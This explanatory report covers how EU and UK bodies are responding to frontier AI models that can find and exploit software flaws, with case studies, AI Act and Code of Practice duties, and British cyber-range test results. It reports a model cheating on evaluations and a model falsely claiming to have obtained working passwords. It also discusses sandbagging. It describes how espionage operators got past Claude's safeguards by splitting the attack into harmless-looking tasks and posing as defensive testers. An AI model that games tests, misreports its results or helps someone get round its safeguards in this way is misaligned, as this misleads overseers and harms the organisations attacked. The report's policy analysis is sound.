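# How European regulators are responding to the cyber capabilities of frontier AI models

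## What dual-use cyber capability is, and which European bodies deal with it

A frontier model is one of the most advanced AI models available or under development at a given time. By 2026 the strongest could find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Security teams want this ability to repair the flaws, while criminals and hostile states want it to break in. For this reason, the American company Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release its new model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, reported in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that Anthropic gave the model to twelve launch partners and over 40 other organisations, for defensive work only. Authorities in the European Union, its member states and the United Kingdom then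 had to work out who may test, use or restrict such a model.

An ability that serves both cyber defence and attack is usually called a dual-use cyber capability. "Dual-use" comes from export control, where it covers goods with civilian and military uses. The two uses overlap more in software than in most goods, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work on the same code.

### The life of one flaw

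Linux is a free operating system that runs a large part of the world's servers. In 2017 its developers made a mistake while changing a part of the kernel, the core of the system, that handles encryption. The mistake let an ordinary user overwrite four bytes in the kernel's working copy of a file that only the administrator may alter. If the file is a program that runs with administrator rights, four bytes are enough to take over the machine. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2026-005* (2026) describes the flaw, known as Copy Fail, and rates its severity 7.8 out of 10.

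Copy Fail was a zero-day for nine years. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not know about and so have had no days to fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher* reports that Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, found it with the firm's AI tool for analysing source code. CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* credits the tool with the discovery, so it is hard to say how much of the work was Lee's.

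*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers had a model search for such flaws. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain a bug. Separate copies then took one file each, starting with the most likely. Each copy read the code, identified a possible flaw, ran the program to test for it and wrote up the result. A final copy filtered out the trivial reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They turned up a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash machines remotely, and several dozen other findings.

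An attacker can follow the same procedure and keep the results secret. Getting started does not require a restricted model. CERT-EU built its own automated attack-testing system from publicly available models before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and found real, exploitable flaws in production-grade applications.

To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, meaning code or a method that turns the flaw into unauthorised access or damage. Defenders write exploits too, to prove that a flaw is serious and to check that a fix holds. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that the improvement in exploiting them alarmed Anthropic most. Given flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit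 twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Carlini and colleagues ran this test without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally confines an attack, so an exploit that worked in the test would not necessarily give an attacker access to a real user's computer.

Copy Fail has a similar limit. An attacker must already have some access to the machine, as a researcher at the security firm Rapid7 told CyberScoop, and would usually need a second flaw to get that access. This is why CERT-EU worries more about models' ability to chain several flaws into one attack than about the number of flaws they find.

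Lee reported Copy Fail to the Linux kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, before telling the public. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives maintainers time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, the developers committed a fix on 1 April, the flaw was added to the public catalogue on 22 April, and it was publicly disclosed on 29 April. A working exploit was public within a day of the disclosure.

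Linux is developed in public, so anyone could read the fix four weeks before the announcement. Attackers routinely compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a fix repairs, and models have made this cheaper. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The model picked out 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000. Such work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

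Defenders face a different problem at this stage, which is the volume of reports. In April 2026 HackerOne, the largest platform that pays researchers for reporting flaws, suspended new submissions to its programme for open-source software. AI-generated reports, some genuine and some worthless, had overwhelmed the people who had to check them and fix the flaws. Anthropic hired contractors to check its model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but maintainers had by then fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the company had found.

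A fix protects a system only once a distributor has packaged it and an administrator has installed it. On 30 April CERT-EU found no fixed package for Amazon Linux, SUSE or the affected versions of Ubuntu, and could not determine whether Red Hat had one. It advised administrators to switch off the faulty component in the meantime. CyberScoop, however, reported that the major distributors had issued patches before the disclosure. CERT-EU is probably more reliable here, since it checked each distributor and cited their security pages. The US cybersecurity agency added Copy Fail to its catalogue of exploited flaws on the Friday after the disclosure, and within five days hundreds of further exploits were circulating, most of them apparently AI-made copies of the original.

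Time-to-patch is the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the installation of its fix. In large organisations it is typically 30 to 60 days, according to CERT-EU, because a hasty update can itself bring a system down. CERT-EU also cites Google's estimate of the average time to exploitation, which fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days in Google's 2026 report, meaning that attackers struck on average a week before a patch existed. The estimate covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and it does not measure the effect of AI. Most of the fall probably has other causes, since Opus 4.6 still had a near-zero success rate at writing exploits unaided in Anthropic's own tests in early 2026. State-backed groups have run exploit research programmes for years, and AI allows more people to keep up with them.

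Models can also help repair flaws. Google DeepMind's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by April 2026, and CERT-EU's system drafts a patch for every flaw it confirms. But a model may misjudge a flaw or write a patch that introduces a new one, so someone has to test each patch, whereas an attacker can discard failed exploits and needs only one that works.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more from language models than attackers in the long run. They compare the models with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers also seemed at first to help mainly attackers, but are now a standard defensive tool. The comparison is reasonable for finding flaws but weaker for everything that comes afterwards. In the Copy Fail case, the slow part was getting a finished fix onto people's machines.

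### Why nobody can simply remove the skill

It seems hard to train a model that programs well but cannot attack software. Anthropic says that it never explicitly trained Mythos Preview to break into software, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at patching. This is plausible because a programmer fixing a flaw has to understand which unexpected input makes the code misbehave and what happens next, and writing an exploit starts with the same knowledge.

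Anthropic has tried to reduce cyber capabilities separately from general ability. While training Claude Opus 4.7, which it released to the public, the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", according to a statement quoted by ITPro. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, but it was also weaker in general, so the comparison does not show how much the training achieved. Anthropic did not deliberately train a later model, Claude Opus 5, on cyber tasks, but the model's scores on cyber evaluations still rose as its general ability grew, Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* reported.

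So the company mostly leaves the skill in the model and controls who can use it. Opus 4.7 came with filters that detect and block high-risk requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* describes them as a trial before any wider release of models like Mythos. Filters can't easily distinguish users by intent, because a request to find a flaw in a program reads the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or an attacker. Providers therefore also check who is asking. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security professionals who qualify get one of three tiers of access with fewer blocks. The program includes Claude Opus 5.5, which the company calls its most capable cyber model yet. Releasing a model to selected users under conditions is called structured access.

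These controls work only while the model stays on the provider's computers. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters, so anyone can download one and remove its safeguards with some further training. CERT-EU expects the most advanced exploit-writing skills to remain with closed models for longer, but it also sees the gap narrowing. If that is right, structured access gives defenders a head start of uncertain length.

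### Two bodies of law

European law addresses the problem through both AI law and cybersecurity law. The main AI law is the AI Act, which places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable models. Cybersecurity law covers those who make or run software and networks, through the NIS2 Directive for critical sectors, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for finance and the Cyber Resilience Act for products with digital components.

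Cybersecurity law requires a hospital with Linux servers, for example, to manage the risk from a flaw like Copy Fail. Once the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, in December 2027, the company that sells the hospital its version of Linux will also have to handle reported flaws properly. Cybersecurity law doesn't govern how an AI company releases a model that can find such flaws, which is a matter for AI law. AI law, in turn, does nothing to get the hospital's servers patched. The two overlap in places, since the AI Act also sets security requirements for AI systems that operators use in critical infrastructure.

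The powers over model providers come from AI regulation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about a model, demand access to evaluate it, and require measures against its risks. According to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Commission can ultimately fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

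### Who does what

Within the Commission, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, advises it and can alert it to a model that poses a systemic risk. The AI Board brings together representatives of the member states to coordinate how they apply the AI Act.

ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, advises governments and companies and runs shared services such as the European vulnerability database. CERT-EU protects the EU's own institutions and helps them respond to attacks. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, is preparing a platform with ENISA where organisations can test AI for defensive work.

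Each member state also has its own cybersecurity authority. Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI warn of threats, help victims of serious attacks and supervise operators of important networks. In finance, the European Central Bank directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. Three European authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, write common standards and oversee the technology suppliers the sector depends on most.

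In the United Kingdom, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models. It also coordinates an international network of similar institutes that includes the AI Office. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations and helps them respond to attacks.

| Body | Legal basis | Power over model providers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | AI Act; part of the Commission | Carries out the Commission's supervision and enforcement |
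| Scientific Panel | AI Act | Advice and alerts to the AI Office |
| AI Board | AI Act | Advice and coordination only |
| ENISA | Cybersecurity Act of 2019 | None under the AI Act |
| CERT-EU | Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841 | None |
| Joint Research Centre | Department of the Commission | None of its own |
| BSI, ANSSI | National law | None over general-purpose models under the AI Act |
| European Central Bank | EU banking supervision law | None; it supervises banks |
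| European financial authorities | Their founding regulations; DORA | Only over a provider designated as a critical supplier to finance |
| AISI | No statute of its own; part of a ministry | None; it tests by agreement with providers |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Part of GCHQ, which has a statutory basis | None |

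## Before 2026: cyber attack as a risk written into the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, almost two years before Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. Language models in mid-2024 could help a hacker with small tasks, but there was little public evidence that they had made serious attacks easier. Legislators were still able to include the risk of cyber attacks because the Act covers foreseeable harm as well as harm that has already happened.

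### A risk defined in advance

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk, and the European Commission repeats the definition in its Action Plan. A systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the businesses that build on a model and their customers.

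A model that can attack widely used software fits most of this definition, since a single flaw in Linux exposes servers in every sector. The reference to the value chain fits less well, because the victims of an attack need not have any connection with the model or its provider. The condition about high-impact capabilities probably matters more in practice. A fairly weak model can write convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. AI-written phishing therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

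Cyberattacks appear in recital 110 rather than in the definition itself. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose and guide its interpretation but impose no duties. Recital 110 lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks that need attention, and gives vulnerability discovery, exploitation and operational use as examples. It attributes the list to "international approaches" and cites no incidents.

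The wording of Recital 110 closely follows commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in July 2023 and that the G7 countries adapted for a code of conduct that October. The White House text added that such capabilities could also be useful for defence. Recital 110 leaves this out, so the Act treats the capabilities purely as a danger. The question of how European defenders might get access to them did not come up until 2026.

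In *Risk without borders*, the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, found that the Act covers some kinds of malicious use better than others, though it does explicitly mention cyberattacks.

### Which models the rules cover

Under Article 51, a model enters the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities according to suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. To make the first condition workable, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one calculation with decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and 10^25 is ten million billion billion.

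The amount of computation is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, but a provider knows it early. Companies have to reserve computing power well before they start training, which is recital 112's reason for expecting early notification. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before the provider has finished training it.

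The provider may argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. If the provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk. Providers can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation it made on its own initiative or after an alert, but only after six months and with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

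The threshold does not measure cyber skill. A very large model might exceed it and be mediocre at attacking software, while a small model trained extensively in security work might stay below it and still write good exploits. The Commission would then have to notice the small model and designate it.

The threshold may also catch too many models. The experts who drafted the Code of Practice assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to 5 to 15 providers, and warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold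 a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026, although he expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The Commission's fact page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

A higher threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on the few strongest models. But as algorithms improve, developers can get the same abilities with less computation, so a higher threshold could also exempt dangerous models from the rules. To account for this, Recital 111 calls for regular adjustment of the threshold and for capability benchmarks to supplement it. For cyber risk, the benchmarks would help more than adjusting the threshold because they could test cyber capabilities directly.

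Article 55 sets out the duties, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises as four obligations. Providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against digital and physical intrusion. Under recital 114, providers should evaluate a model particularly before first placing it on the market, and the evaluation should include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

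### One model through the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how a provider should test for cyber risk or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. Independent experts drafted it over nine months with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. A company can sign it or prove its compliance another way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) offers signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty.

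The Code's Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it in full, along with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. To see how the chapter works, suppose a company that has signed it is training a new model and expects it to be good at finding software flaws.

The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how it assesses and limits systemic risks. It must finalise the Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The Framework includes an estimate of when the company will have a model more dangerous than any it has built. In principle, this could warn the AI Office of a jump like the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview,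 if the company foresees it.

**Identifying the risk.** The company next lists the systemic risks its model could pose. It can choose most of them itself, but every signatory must include four: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. Early drafts also put risks to fundamental rights in this group. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters moved them to an optional list because they thought companies building on a model should answer for uses its developer cannot foresee.

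The chapter defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model might let newcomers carry out attacks that used to require experts, or make experts much more effective, for example by automating vulnerability discovery and exploit writing. The company has to write scenarios of how this could happen, such as a criminal gang using the model to find a flaw in hospital software and write ransomware for it. It can also consider the balance between offence and defence, including how many people would want to misuse the model and how capable they are.

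**Testing.** The company must use test methods that are at least state of the art. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find abilities nobody thought to measure. A model that refuses dangerous requests would look less capable than it is, so testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, for instance by giving it software tools, more computing time or further training. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly in a test. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

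The company also tests its safeguards, including against people who try to get around them. It combines the results with other information, such as past incidents and expert interviews, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities and a sum in euros, or a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", which makes it hard to compare estimates from different companies.

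For cyber offence, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company might set a lower tier at exploiting known flaws in small programs and a higher one at breaking into a simulated company network without human help. The Framework describes the safeguards that each tier requires.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model improves after testing or the safeguards fail. If the risk is too high, the company must not go ahead. It must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. The same rule applies to further development and internal use, where a model could also do damage.

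**Choosing safeguards.** Measure 5.1 gives examples of safeguards but leaves the choice to the company. The company can filter what users ask and what the model answers, train the model to refuse certain requests, or stage access. To stage access, it can admit only vetted users at first, widen access as it learns how they use the model, or initially keep the model's parameters private. The drafters listed staged access as a safeguard nine months before Anthropic used it for Mythos Preview.

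Any safeguard the company chooses has to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it, including retraining of the model. This is hard to achieve for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot take it back after release.

The company must also prevent theft of the model. It must at least plan for dishonest insiders and for outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The chapter doesn't name state intelligence services, but a company must also plan for any other attackers it expects, and a company whose model writes good exploits would reasonably expect these services to be among them. A model weaker than one already available for download is exempt.

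Under Appendix 3.5, external evaluators must also test the model. They must be financially and organisationally independent of the company, and they need expertise in the risk, adequate information security and the same kind of access as the company's own testers. The company can skip external testing if the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one that has been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call of 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must count the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty when it judges the risk.

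External testing continues after release. The company must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not punish them for what they publish, and it normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

**The Model Report.** The company explains its decision to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report gives the reasons the risk is acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also includes the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by external evaluators. The company must update the report when something important changes, and normally every six months if the model is among its most capable.

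The AI Office must receive the report by the time the company places the model on the market. It may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the company is acting in good faith and has received an interim report from it. The chapter does not make release conditional on approval, so officials may get their first full account of a dangerous model on the day customers start using it. When only selected organisations receive a model, it is also harder to determine when the company has placed it on the EU market, and therefore when the report is due.

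If someone later uses the model in an attack, the company has to send an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm.

| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
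| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a well-founded suspicion is enough. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines are short, but a company may learn of its model's involvement months later or never, because attackers seldom reveal which model they used. The provider of a closed model can at least search its logs, while the developer of an open-weight model has no logs of what people do with it on their own machines.

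### The company sets its own limits

An obvious criticism of this procedure is that each company sets its own tiers. Two companies with equally capable models could set different limits, and the one with looser limits could release its model sooner. Companies also have a commercial reason to set limits that their next model will not exceed or, if it does exceed them, to judge their safeguards good enough.

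In their reply, the drafters cited difficult trade-offs and challenging legal constraints but did not say which of them led to this choice. A better reason, given in the chapter's recitals, is that experts are still working out how to assess these models. A fixed limit on cyber capabilities written in July 2025 might well have been out of date by the following spring.

The drafters did restrict the companies' freedom. A company must use tiers for cyber offence, though for some other risks it may replace them with different criteria. It has to justify its tiers in writing, and the AI Office sees the unredacted text. The company also has to divide responsibility for risk among several people. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In the arrangement the Code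 recommends to larger companies, the head of research or product may own a risk, while the executive who monitors its handling has no responsibility for research or products. This separation helps prevent carelessness, but all of these people may still work for the same company.

The AI Office has begun to narrow the companies' discretion through interpretation. Some safety frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, which typically let a company accept a danger because other models already pose it. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict standards of evidence. Without this limit, one company's careless release could have given all the others a reason to lower their standards.

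The drafters' argument works well against writing a fixed number into the Code, but less well against letting the AI Office set the tiers and revise them as models improve. To do this, the AI Office would need people who understand the models at least as well as the companies do, and in 2025 it had too few of them. The drafters asked for 100 staff in its AI safety unit, and for a separate team to follow developments at the frontier, because no one was assigned to do this at the time. They also proposed reviewing the chapter regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

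### Who signed

The first 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed. Google warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains all the duties relevant to cyber risk. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the company called requirements in the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said that the copyright rules went too far.

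Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code at all, according to the law firm UGGC Avocats in *AI Act*. Article 55 of the Act applies whether or not a provider has signed, so Meta has to prove its compliance in some other way. UGGC Avocats expected the Commission to apply stricter checks to companies that had not signed. Signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The American government complained that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign.

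In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories of the whole Code, plus xAI. By September it listed 21, plus xAI. Eight little-known organisations, including Lawise, Humane Technology and the Cyber Institute, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission did not explain the changes alongside the list. None of the eight was a leading developer of frontier models, so the shorter list covers about as much of the cyber risk as the longer one. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, both of which have released powerful open-weight models, were on neither list.

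Signing the Code is also only a promise to follow it. In July 2026, just before the Commission gained the power to check compliance, OpenAI explained how its safety work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

### The evidence at the end of 2025

European statistics still showed little of the danger that the Act and the Code described. ENISA's Threat Landscape of October 2025 analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. About three quarters were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic to make it stop responding. Political activists launched most of these, and few of the attacks caused real disruption. About 60% of intrusions began with phishing and about 21% with the exploitation of software flaws.

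ENISA found AI in widespread use. By early 2025, AI-supported campaigns reportedly made up more than 80% of the phishing and similar deception observed worldwide. The European Commission later cited the ENISA report when it called AI a defining element of the threat landscape. That description fits phishing, though the percentage depends heavily on what counts as AI-supported. The finding is weak evidence for the risk in the Code, which concerns large, sophisticated attacks that only the most advanced models make possible.

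Stronger evidence came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that its model had largely carried out. The company had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

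The operators chose the targets and built a system in which copies of Claude examined the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The operators got past the safeguards by breaking the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and telling Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive testing, a deception that worked because defenders make the same requests.

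Anthropic was the only source for most of this account, and security researchers complained that it had published no technical traces that would let other organisations check their own networks. The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret, since choosing a target may take a minute and matter more than hours of scanning. The model sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

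## April to December 2026: the British tests and what they showed

Few people outside Anthropic could check what it had reported about the 2025 espionage campaign. But after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Britain's AISI published its own test results within six days. AISI has no model to sell, so its figures gave policymakers firmer evidence than Anthropic's own.

### An attack in 32 steps

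AISI has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. It started with questions in a chat window and moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small target system and find hidden data, the "flag". No model could solve expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

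Each of these challenges tests one skill, whereas an attack on a company takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which it can try out whole attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network. The attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task, in which the model has to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. The model works with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. It has to explore the network, exploit flaws to get into machines, and steal login details to move on to others. It also has to take software apart to learn how it works. AISI groups the steps into nine milestones, so it can see how far a failed attempt got. Each attempt could use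 up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

A small gain in reliability at each step can produce many more completed attacks, which helps explain the jump. In a rough calculation where every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt, a model needs a 96% chance of success at each step to finish three attempts in ten, and a 98% chance to finish six in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry them, but small gains can still have a large effect.

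In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower's network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

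With only ten attempts per version, luck could explain some of the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. At the 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and six in ten with a rate between about 26% and 88%. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, since the earlier version could not complete it.

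GPT-5.5's result probably mattered more to governments than Mythos Preview's, because it showed that a second company had reached about the same level within weeks. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level challenges and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These scores don't establish which model is better, because the 2.8-point gap is smaller than the 4.4-point change in Mythos Preview's own score since April, when AISI gave it 73%.

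Some sceptics took the similarity as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). AISI's results support the sceptics on one point, that the model was not unique, but the ability is still real. If it comes from general progress in reasoning and coding, as Digital Watch suggests it may, holding back one company's model delays the problem only until a competitor releases a similar one.

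### What the simulated networks lacked

The Last Ones had no security team and none of the defensive software that companies often run. A model was not penalized for setting off an alarm, and it started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain first. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

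Despite this limitation, the finding is relevant to many organisations because they are weakly defended. If nobody is watching the network, an attacker who fails can try again. At a success rate of three in ten, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a monitored network, the first failure may alert the defenders.

The tests could also understate what models can do. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more. But AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that takes an unintended shortcut can get credit for a skill it has not shown, although a real attacker would use the shortcut too.

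### How fast the tasks get longer

AISI also tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it. AISI calculates the time horizon by running the model on a set of short cyber challenges. It timed experts on over a third of these and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

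Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models' results over time to get a doubling time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. In December 2025 the science ministry, DSIT, published AISI's estimate of eight months in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months.

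Data from two other groups gave similar rates. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models against ten professional security experts (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). AISI also calculated a doubling time from the data of METR, a research non-profit that measures software engineering, which overlaps with cyber work but is broader.

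| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research | Offensive cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR's data, calculated by AISI | Software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a new, faster trend, partly because its tests had become too easy. Only six tasks took a human eight hours or more, and the longest took twelve. AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget for the ranges. Mythos Preview still solved all six every time, so AISI could not measure the model's limit with this method.

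The February estimate changes little when any single model is left out, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the figures for how long the tasks take people are uncertain, especially for the longest tasks. None of the estimates measures actual attacks either, so a doubling of the time a model can work alone does not mean a doubling of the damage it causes.

Even so, the pace is awkward for regulators, because the Code of Practice normally allows six months between reports on a leading model. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow about 2.4-fold in that time.

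Structured access also delays the spread of cyber capabilities by less than it used to. In July AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the newer figure holds, anyone may be able to download a model with the cyber skills of Mythos Preview before the end of 2026.

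### When the models went beyond the task

AISI's spring tests measured what models could do when told to attack. Its next reports dealt with attacks that nobody had asked for.

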